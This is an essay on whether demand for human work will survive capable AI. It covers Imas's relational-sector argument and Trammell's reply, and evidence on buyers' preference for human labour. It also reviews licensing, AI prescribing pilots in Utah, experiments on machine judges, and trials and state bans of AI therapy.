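The most developed case that buyers will have the money comes from Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026). Imas is an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI (artificial general intelligence) economics at Google DeepMind. He starts from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things, which other workers had to provide. He expects AI to repeat this in four steps:

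1. AI lowers the price of commodities, meaning goods whose buyers do not care who made them.
2. Lower prices raise real income, because the same money buys more.
3. People who become richer do not buy proportionally more of everything. They shift their spending towards the relational sector, Imas's name for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them.
4. Human services cannot become cheaper in the same way, since a machine version would be a different product. They therefore grow expensive relative to everything else and take up still more of the budget, an effect that economists call Baumol's cost disease.

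For the third step, Imas relies on a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors. He also cites American spending data for 2022. The richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

These figures show that richer people buy more of the services that humans have mostly provided so far, but not that they buy them because a human provides them. Parents who pay for a tutor may only want their child to learn algebra, and would happily switch to software that taught it equally well. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel held with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, Imas agreed that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational. He would collect it by asking customers what they would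 pay to keep a person doing one task, such as a doctor delivering the diagnosis after machines have done everything else.

His opening example, Starbucks, has the same weakness. The coffee chain tried automating more of its work, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes on cups with getting customers to stay longer, but of these only the notes need a human.

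Imas concedes that the share of national income going to workers as a whole may well shrink, even while the relational sector employs a lot of people. He also thinks the argument works best for rich countries. In an interview for *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he added that the hopeful version depends on the change being slow enough for workers to move.

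### How large the human share could become

The size of the relational sector depends on its income elasticity, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1%. If spending grows as income to the power *e*, its share of the budget grows as income to the power *e* − 1. For example, if *e* is 1.5, a household that spends 10% of its $50,000 income, or $5,000, on human services would spend about 11.2 times as much, or $55,900, if its income rose fivefold to $250,000. The share would grow by a factor of the square root of five, from 10% to about 22%.

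The value of 1.5 is an assumption, and it could not hold forever, because after a hundredfold rise in income the household would spend its entire budget on human services.

The example also assumes that everybody gets richer. Suppose instead that a town has 100 such households, and the whole gain goes to the ten that own the machines. The other 90 stay at $50,000, and each owner gets $2.05 million.

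| Case | Town's income | Spending on human services | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | $5 million | $0.5 million | 10% |
| Everyone's income rises fivefold | $25 million | $5.6 million | 22% |
| Ten owners take the gain and spend it all | $25 million | $13.6 million | 54% |
| Ten owners take the gain and reinvest 90% of their income | $25 million | $0.9 million | 3.5% |

With *e* above 1, inequality alone raises the human share, because very rich households would devote most of their spending to human services. But if owners spend everything, the $13.6 million would go to the people who do the work. If those people were the other 90 households, they would earn about $150,000 each, which contradicts the assumption that they are stuck at $50,000.

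Reinvestment is the greater threat. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres. Such investment now pays builders and engineers, but it would pay no wages if machines did the building. Human services would then bring the 90 households less than $10,000 each. They would need savings, shares or benefits to make up the rest, and Imas worries that people who live on benefits would be at the mercy of whoever is in power.

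Imas expects rich owners to spend more eventually, because the return on new machines should fall once people have most of what machines can give them. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, replied that some people never seem to have enough capital. Those people save the most, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth, and their tastes would determine what the economy produces.

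People's preference for human service would not be enough to make everyone gain equally. Human services would bring in $55,900 per household, so the remaining $194,000 would have to come from widely shared ownership of the machines or from redistribution.

### Competition from goods nobody has invented yet

The budget example treats the list of things for sale as fixed. Trammell's main argument is that the list will keep growing, mostly with things that machines make. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he first shows how strong the opposite case can look. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only up to one, and each addition is worth less than the last. If the supply of human services is fixed at one unit per person, their share of all spending in his formula is 9% when there is one unit of machine goods,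 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten. By then people have nearly everything machine goods can offer, so they bid for human services like the singer's instead.

An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have made the same forecast, that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. After a thousand years of growth, the share that goes to singers is still tiny, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Trammell told Patel that his central prediction is that this pattern will continue, though it "could go either way". A commenter on Imas's essay applies this to its evidence about the rich, arguing that the spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would be a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 spends money today.

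Imas replies that cars could replace horses because a horse was only a means of getting somewhere, whereas in the relational sector, replacing the human makes the product worth less. Trammell agrees that some goods are like this, but he thinks people may still lose interest in them because they take time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not ride with a human driver even for free. Similarly, people who go to a concert give up other ways to spend the evening, and those alternatives get better as machine entertainment improves.

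Trammell's argument is stronger over the long run, since nothing in Imas's four steps prevents new machine goods from absorbing the extra income, but it is less clear who is right about the next few decades. Singers are an unusual example because one recording can reach millions of people, so a public that loves human voices may still pay very few humans to sing. A nurse or a hairdresser, by contrast, can serve only a few people a day.

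### Rarity and self-expression

Buyers may value human work partly because it lets them have something that others can't. In experiments by Imas and Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others would be barred from buying it. Buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off, and the exclusion was random, so it was not evidence of quality. In auctions, excluding some people at random raised the remaining bidders' offers.

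Imas then tested with Graelin Mandel whether AI work can have this kind of value. People bid for art prints that were either the only copy or one of many. According to Imas, being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% but that of AI-made prints by only 21%, apparently because bidders felt that somebody could always generate another AI print. He made a stronger claim to Patel, that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value to human work than to AI work.

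Human attention is exclusive, because a teacher can't give the hour she spends with one child to another. But the wish to have what others lack can't sustain demand for human service for everyone, since having a human tutor would no longer be a distinction if every child had one. Imas also told Lichtenberg that performers and art are "red herrings", and that his case rests on workers such as baristas, nurses and teachers, whose customers value ordinary human contact. The prints are therefore evidence about the part of the relational sector that he thinks matters less.

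Self-expression is another reason to prefer a human. In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (2021), Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed, where a person or a supervised robot could do the work with identical results. On a six-point scale where 6 meant a strong preference for the human, the average was 5.0 for getting a tattoo and 4.0 for removing one. In another experiment, people preferred human-made frames for their glasses but had no preference about who made the lenses.

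The researchers also varied the purpose of a single product. Participants imagined they were doctors choosing between two printed posters of a skull, one designed by a human and one by an algorithm. They favoured the human design about twice as strongly when the poster was meant to decorate the office as when it was meant to explain anatomy to patients.

Granulo and colleagues attribute this preference to a desire for uniqueness, since people expect robots to make identical copies. They suggest that the preference might weaken if AI produced a different design for each customer, which it can now do cheaply. The art print results are evidence against this, because bidders still gave less credit to an AI print when it was the only copy. Nobody in the tattoo, poster or glasses experiments had to pay extra for human work, so those experiments show that people prefer it but not how much they would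 buy at a higher price.

### Chess, sport and art

Chess is the oldest clear test of whether people stay interested in human performance once machines are better. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and today's programs are far stronger than any person. Forethought notes that people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch programs, and Trammell finds it hard to imagine that football will ever be different. Players use programs to find the best move in a position, but spectators, like those at a sprint, pay to see people compete.

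This is good evidence that a preference for humans can last, but not that it can support many jobs. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of the American economy, and its wages come to less than 0.6%. Broadcasting lets a few stars serve the whole audience, so even a large rise in spending might create few jobs.

Whether buyers will pay for human art depends on what they want the picture for. Columbia Business School reports experiments suggesting that human artists can protect their prices by drawing a clear contrast between their work and AI images. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace before and after it admitted labeled AI images. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they concluded that AI images substitute for human ones. Someone who needs a picture for a brochure probably chooses it more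 for its function than for what it expresses.

The strongest evidence against a general preference for human work comes from computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three studies with 1,025 Americans in a real-money market. Human designers and an AI working on its own each wrote instructions for an AI coding agent to improve simple games. Buyers then said what they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for games the AI had designed and 37 cents for those by human amateurs. Professionals from creative industries also lost to the AI, although both they and the amateurs had expected to win.

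Telling buyers who had designed each game did not detectably change the AI's lead, which across the studies was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know and 6.0 cents when they did. Adding that the human designer would receive the money did not help either. Buyers who had been told remembered who designed the game about 93% of the time, so they had not simply missed the label.

The experiment was a hard test for human work, because AI wrote the code for every game and humans contributed only the ideas. The result also doesn't rule out a preference worth a few cents. Playing a game for a minute does little to express the buyer's identity, so the result fits the finding that people care less about human labour when a product isn't symbolic. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far the result extends to star markets such as music and books, and they think buyers might care more about a maker they know.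 The result is still a warning to ordinary designers who expect a "human-made" label to protect them.

### Proving that a person did the work

Buyers who want human work often can't recognise it. In the games experiment, buyers who saw no labels estimated a 59% chance that a human had designed the AI games and a 58% chance for the human ones. Columbia Business School describes a similar test with 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in their styles. Participants generally could not tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could.

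When buyers pay more for work labelled as human, sellers have a reason to lie. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a print they knew a person had made and $60 for a machine's, and that working by hand costs the artist $30 more. If buyers believe that a quarter of the prints sold as human are fakes, they will pay $90, which just covers the artist's extra cost. If they believe half are fakes, they will pay only $80. Honest artists then lose money and leave. As they leave, the proportion of fakes rises and the price falls towards $60, so human art could disappear from this market even though every buyer still prefers it.

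A certificate can prevent this only if cheating costs more than the premium, for instance because inspectors visit studios and fine offenders. The artist's own word would not be enough. Chess organisers can keep programs out of a tournament because the players sit in one room, where officials can ban phones and search for hidden devices, but nobody can watch a novelist that closely through two years of work on a book.

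Certifiers would also have to decide how much human work is enough. De Cooman (2025), in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion of the art market*, applies the rules that decide which country a product comes from. EU customs law generally assigns goods made in several countries to the one where they last underwent substantial processing. By analogy, a text would count as human if a person did the last substantial rewriting, regardless of whether a person or AI wrote the first draft.

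*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people marked down work with an AI label even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. Audiences may therefore disagree with TUM School of Management (2026), which says that art made with AI gets its meaning from human direction, selection and refinement, not from the origin of the final output. A certificate that ruled out any use of AI would exclude many working artists, and a looser one that disclosed the AI's part might not earn them much of a premium.

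Customers can see that a barista is human, so they need no certificate to prove it. The social side of such work may also be hard for a machine to imitate when customers know it is a machine. In four experiments reported in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), an AI service agent either chatted about the flu season before turning to the customer's request or skipped the small talk. The small talk backfired, and the researchers suggest this is because customers don't expect it from a machine and find it awkward. That reaction could fade as people get used to talkative machines.

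As long as robots do not pass for people, human workers should find it easier to earn a premium in person than at a distance. Customers of novelists, composers and video tutors may want a human just as much as a café's customers do, but they have to trust somebody's word that a human did the work.

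## Medicine, law and the courts

People who need a prescription or a lawyer have less choice about whether a human serves them than a café's customers do, because the law reserves prescribing and legal practice for licence-holders. A machine ordinarily can't get a licence.

### What a licence protects

A licensing law defines a kind of work, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court, and makes it an offence to do that work without a licence. A board, often dominated by members of the profession, sets the training and exams and can take a licence away.

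A medical licence serves three purposes. Suppose a doctor prescribes a blood-pressure pill that reacts badly with another drug the patient takes. The licence is meant to make such mistakes rare by ensuring that she is competent. It also makes her responsible for them, since the patient can sue her and the medical board can suspend her. And it protects her income, because cheaper practitioners and chatbots aren't allowed to compete with her.

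Better AI affects each reason for letting only doctors prescribe differently. Once a machine makes fewer prescribing errors than doctors do, competence becomes a reason to let it prescribe. Doctors have more need to protect their income, but patients have no reason to pay for that. The need for someone to be responsible still gives the public a reason to keep the rule, because even an excellent machine will sometimes harm someone.

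However, the person who takes responsibility does not have to do the work. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Named solicitors are responsible for what the system produces. A regulator that mainly wanted to protect lawyers' fees would have had reason to refuse. In the United States, the company DoNotPay planned in 2023 to have a chatbot advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. It dropped the plan after what its founder described as threats of prosecution from state bar officials.

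### Doctors' decisions

A California law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the relevant field, must make that decision.

If software judged medical need better than insurers' doctors do, competence would no longer justify this law, but responsibility still would. An insurer saves money when it refuses treatment, so a patient has good reason to want the decision made by someone who could lose a licence over it. Doctors' income may also be a reason for the law. Few doctors make their living reviewing claims, but the California Medical Association sponsored the bill, and its members earn more when insurers approve treatment.

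Utah has moved the other way. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there through a chatbot, under a "regulatory sandbox" that lets officials waive state laws for promising AI products. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or, if the request needs more attention, transfers the patient to a doctor. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to end these reviews soon.

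Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt the pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions. ABC News reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee it are doctors. The board's stated objection is about performance, so good results could resolve it. Its members may also have been defending their authority or their colleagues' income, since Doctronic's co-founder hopes each doctor will be able to manage thousands more patients.

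Utah did not halt the pilot, and by October it had approved a system that writes first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app treats acne in adults, from $4.99 a month according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It can choose only among preapproved treatments, and it offers creams but no pills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out three stages:

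1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample once a week.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. At 96%, they would disagree with the treatment of 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage, and they would see it only after the system had prescribed it. That may be acceptable for acne cream, particularly as doctors also disagree with one another. But in the third stage no doctor will see the decision for most patients, so responsibility will rest mainly with the company and whoever designed the review.

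The pilot may run until October 2027. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment. Its legal basis is less secure, because a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, as Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For Doctronic, at least, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

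The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved it. As of July 2026, federal law still limited prescribing to licensed professionals, and the bill lapses in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, while legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Licensing could require an AI to pass tests as strict as any medical exam, but suspending its licence would punish nobody unless the law also held a person or company responsible for the harm.

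### Who answers for a sentence

Responsibility matters even more in a criminal court, where the decision is meant to hurt. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) explains why people become angry when machines make such decisions. A judge who jails someone unjustly may have it on her conscience. The prospect of guilt makes her think longer, and by risking it she treats the defendant as someone whose fate matters. A machine feels no guilt and cannot be punished or condemned as a person can, and the officials who run it can tell themselves that it made the decision.

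This argument combines several demands. If conscience matters because it makes judges careful, a machine that was careful for other reasons would answer the objection. But if a defendant is owed a judge who feels the weight of the sentence, making machines more accurate will not answer it, though people may come to believe that machines feel that weight too.

Judges are rarely punished for their mistakes, which weakens the argument that a judge must be someone who can be punished. An American judge who wrongly jails somebody is normally immune from being sued for it. The defendant instead gets a written reason, an appeal and, in cases of misconduct, a way to remove the judge. A court could offer appeals against a machine's decisions too. Bridewell and colleagues note that legal systems found ways to punish corporations, but think society has no settled equivalent for AI.

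Another argument for human judges concerns the defendant's part in the trial. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication lets people take part in a decision in a special way, by presenting evidence and arguments that the judge must weigh. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges can't provide this because they compute rather than deliberate. Paar (2026) concludes that making room for AI judges would require radically rethinking the judiciary's role in a democracy.

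Defenders of machine judges reply that human judges are inconsistent. The British barrister David Pannick has suggested that a computer program might make sentences more uniform, exclude irrelevant factors and save money on appeals. A machine is also easier to test for racial bias, because researchers can give it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race. They can't reliably do this with a human judge who remembers the first case.

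The value of a machine's consistency depends on the rule it applies. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* argues that language models trained on past judgments inherit the biases in them and sometimes amplify them. A harsh judge affects the defendants in her own courtroom, but if every court used the same harsh system, no defendant would have a chance of a more lenient judge. But engineers can also correct such a system everywhere at once.

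If a human still decides and a machine only advises, most of the gain in consistency may be lost. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that such advice has changed bail and sentencing decisions little or not at all.

### Experiments with robot courts

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether ordinary people think machine judges are unfair. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who either sought a refund for a camera from an arbitrator, asked for bail, or awaited sentencing for manslaughter. He always lost. They varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

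| Decision | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Sentence | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The algorithm scored about half a point lower on average. The gap looks larger for sentencing, but the difference between the cases could be due to chance. Participants also rated an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence as fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust public courts more than private arbitration, though the stories also differed in many other ways.

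In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap between the human and the algorithm was 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30, and each helped the algorithm about as much as the human. An algorithm that offered both therefore scored about as well as a human who offered neither. It still scored lower than a human who offered both, so these improvements would bring a machine's ratings level only with those of the hurried hearings that many courts now provide.

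The researchers estimated how much of the gap came from different beliefs about the judge. Doubts about accuracy accounted for 29%, doubts about thoroughness for 27%, and doubts that the algorithm understood John's perspective for 12%. The belief that John had less chance to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. These figures depend on strong assumptions, but they suggest that more than half of the gap came from doubts about how well the algorithm would perform, even though participants had read in the story that it was highly accurate.

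This seems to conflict with the surveys in which AI judges ranked among the most feared and least acceptable uses of AI. But the surveys asked about a change that people could still refuse, while John lived in a state where algorithms already decided bail. Perhaps many people would oppose introducing machine judges but, once they were established, find them only slightly less fair than human ones.

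Giving a human the final say can close even the remaining gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. In two further experiments with 7,651 participants, described in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation. People rated this as fair as a purely human decision, even when the judge barely examined the recommendation. Adding the judge closed the gap fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones. Courts could therefore satisfy most of the public with a judge who merely approves the algorithm's recommendation, a danger that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call "human-washing".

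### What courts and arbitrators now require

A recital in the European Union's AI Act, which is a passage explaining the law's purpose, states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. The Act does not list AI judges among its banned practices, but it classes as high-risk any system that helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Providers of such systems will have to make human oversight possible once the relevant duties take effect. The high-risk class also includes some AI used in arbitration and similar proceedings, but not software for clerical tasks such as removing names from judgments.

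American courts have accepted algorithms as aids to judges. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a trial judge could consider a computer-generated risk score when deciding a defendant's sentence without violating the defendant's right to due process.

Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers disputes that parties agree to keep out of court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that can be decided from documents alone. The system analyses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before issuing the award. Two building firms arguing over an invoice mostly want a quick and accurate answer, so much of the reason for human review is to catch the system's mistakes. If its drafts prove reliable, firms will have little reason to keep paying for the review unless they need a human signature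 to enforce the award.

### Who gets protection

Doctors and judges may keep their roles as AI grows more capable because they belong to organised professions and because the public holds at least some of their work sacred. Societies may also protect the jobs that workers care about most.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) gives reason to doubt the third. In June and July 2026, Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. Among those he could classify, a third valued their job mainly for its own sake, including 38% of professionals and 33% of craft workers. When he offered workers a guaranteed income if they quit, 20% refused even 120% of their salary, including 21% of white-collar workers and 17% of blue-collar workers. Attachment to work is therefore spread too evenly to explain why a doctor's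 job has legal protection and a carpenter's usually has less.

Fear of AI is less evenly spread. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. White-collar workers therefore have more reason to ask for protection, and many already have professional associations and licensing boards, though Jacobs did not study who wins protection.

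His results also make it harder to test doctors' motives by guaranteeing their income. Of the workers who valued their job mainly for its own sake, 23% would not leave it for 120% of their salary, compared with 14% of those who valued it mainly for pay and benefits. A doctor who still opposed AI after receiving such a guarantee might be motivated by love of the work rather than by greed or repugnance.

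Organisation alone did not protect doctors in Utah, where the board could write a letter but could not stop the pilot. Doctors won in California, and one difference is that SB 1120 set doctors and patients against insurers, while a ban on automatic renewals would make patients spend more time and money. Professions may do best when the rule they want also protects the public from another group. Two cases can't establish this, and they don't separate the effect of organisation from that of sacredness, because medicine has both.

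Childcare would be a better test, since using AI for it scored near the top for repugnance, but childcare workers are poorly paid and rarely well organised. If legislatures reserve childcare for humans before routine legal drafting, public feeling probably matters more than lobbying. If they reserve legal drafting first, the reverse is more likely.

### Which rules should give way first

The conditions drawn from earlier moral limits give different forecasts for the four main cases.

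| Role | What favours machines | What favours people |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing prescriptions | Too few doctors in many places, use at home by phone, other states that waive their rules | Organised doctors, though without a veto in Utah |
| Denying insurance claims | Lower costs for insurers | Patients whom a denial visibly harms, organised doctors |
| Arbitrating business disputes | Parties who can take their dispute elsewhere | Arbitrators, who depend on the parties for work |
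| Sentencing criminals | Backlogs in some courts | Judges and lawyers with influence over court rules, trials that cannot move, perhaps a human as part of the role |

Prescription renewals will probably be the first of these tasks handed to AI. Supporters can already defend the change respectably as care for people who would otherwise go without, and can point to patients who get their pills on time. But a death from a missed drug interaction would also have an identifiable victim, and could set the change back by years. Arbitration will probably follow, with human review ending for small commercial claims before consumer ones. Doctors will probably keep control of insurance denials longer, even though software could do that work too, because it is hard to find a sympathetic person whom an automatic refusal has helped.

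Sentencing will probably be the last of these roles to open to AI, if it opens at all. The experiments suggest that people want human judges less because they believe only a human can hear a defendant than because they doubt AI's accuracy, and better systems could remove that doubt. But most people are already satisfied if a judge approves the AI's sentences, so legislators would gain little by removing the judge.

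These forecasts would be wrong if, for example, a state let a machine sentence people without a judge but still required doctors to approve every prescription renewal.

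## Care and therapy

Anyone with a phone can choose to confide in an AI, whereas defendants can't choose who sentences them. Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Yet in surveys, Americans rank family therapists and childcare workers among the occupations it would be most wrong to automate. The gap between what people say and what they do is probably widest in care, though part of it comes from wording. Someone who thinks therapists should be human may not regard chatting with an AI about a break-up as therapy.

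### What a human carer adds

Part of a carer's work is to produce results, such as a clean bed or a calmer patient. A human carer may also show that the patient matters to her by giving up her time, as a friend does when she listens for an hour instead of doing something else. Like the patient, she can fall ill or lose a parent. She may also still be there next month. The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that people value empathy partly because it tells them how close and committed somebody will be in future. Empathy that takes no time or effort to produce is a much weaker predictor of this.

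People are poor judges of how much effort went into a written message, and in experiments they thought AI had put more effort into its replies than humans had. A chatbot can also write convincingly about grief, so readers can't tell whether the writer is capable of grieving unless they know who wrote the message. A continuing relationship is easier to check because people can see whether a friend turns up. Software that remembers earlier conversations can imitate some of this by asking how a job interview went, but it can't give practical help such as driving someone to hospital.

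### Better words, worse label

Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked outside observers to compare AI and human replies to people's experiences, with the human replies chosen for their quality. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that observers found the AI more compassionate, even when trained crisis responders wrote the human replies. This held whether or not the observers knew which replies were the AI's.

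*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI. Participants who were told that the reply came from a human found it more empathic and supportive than those who were told it came from AI. The label mattered most for replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings.

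In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Stanford student Zhao (2025) repeated one of these studies with 272 people and a different AI model. The human label again raised ratings, this time by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the words and the label have separate effects. Suppose people rate replies from 1 to 7, AI wording adds 0.8 points, and a human label adds 0.5:

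| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrote it | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| AI wrote it | 6.3 | 5.8 |

The AI's replies score higher than the human replies when both carry the same label, but the same reply scores higher when it is labeled as human. When every label is true, the AI's replies still score higher, 5.8 to 5.5, though the gap is smaller. The human replies would score higher if the label effect were larger or the human writers were better.

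Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a misfortune, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and then choose a reply from one of two accurately labeled piles, "human" or "AI". Across four studies, participants chose the human pile 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and felt more heard by them. The AI's replies scored about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when undergraduates had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher in a study that used carefully selected human replies.

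That is a much weaker preference than the wording of surveys suggests. In the study where 148 people asked for replies about their own lives, about a quarter chose AI most of the time. British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports a stronger preference among Rubin's participants, some of whom would wait days or weeks for a human reply. But waiting is easy in an experiment, and someone who can't sleep at two in the morning may not be able to wait.

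All the human replies came from strangers, so these studies leave out the relationship that Perry thinks gives empathy much of its value. A clumsy message from a sister might comfort someone more than a well-worded one from a stranger or a machine.

### Trials of AI therapy

Therapy also has to make people better, and researchers can measure whether it does. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), the best-known trial, tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth laboratory built for therapy. The trial recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half were given the chatbot for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. Among users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about eating, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson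 Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

Users improved significantly more than people who waited, and they rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. But some people get better while they wait, so the chatbot accounts for only part of the 51% improvement. The trial also didn't compare it with a therapist. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. By July 2026, further Therabot trials were finishing or about to begin.

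*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a larger trial that tested whether patients do worse if they think a machine is helping them. The researchers recruited 263 adults for a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to question their fears and face them. Some patients received weekly written feedback from a human and others from AI. The researchers told half of each group the truth about the source and misled the other half. A psychologist checked every AI message before it went out but never changed one.

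Before the course, 74% found the prospect of human feedback more credible. Afterwards, the researchers detected no effect of the feedback's actual or believed source on patients' symptoms or on their bond with whoever wrote to them. Patients who received human feedback scored 1.15 points better on a 68-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't establish that AI feedback is as good. The trial stopped well short of its planned 480 participants, and its results were consistent with a human advantage of almost six points, when the researchers had set 3.3 as the largest acceptable. Many patients also doubted what they had been told about the source of the feedback. The biggest problem is that patients who received feedback did no better than a group who took the course without any, so AI may have matched the human therapists at a task that made little difference.

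Other trials provide weaker evidence than they first appear to. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a benefit for depression but none for anxiety. Eight of the ten trials used older chatbots that select from prepared responses. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI gets people to engage more with therapy, not whether it can replace the therapist.

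*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial that assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or neither. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with using neither, and the difference between them was not significant. If that holds up in larger trials, people in a state that bans therapy chatbots will still have a legal substitute that works about as well.

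### What the bans forbid

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy offered to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions, or communicate therapeutically with clients. The Act defines therapeutic communication to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. So an Illinois therapist who let a chatbot console a client between appointments would break the law, even if the client had asked for it.

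The Act exempts religious counselling, support from people who have been through similar troubles, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Other states have set different limits.

| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Nevada (2025) | No AI system programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it |
| Utah (2025) | Mental health chatbots may operate but must disclose that they are not human |
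| Maine (2026) | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Vermont (2026) | No mental health services from AI acting independently |
| Tennessee (2026) | No AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |

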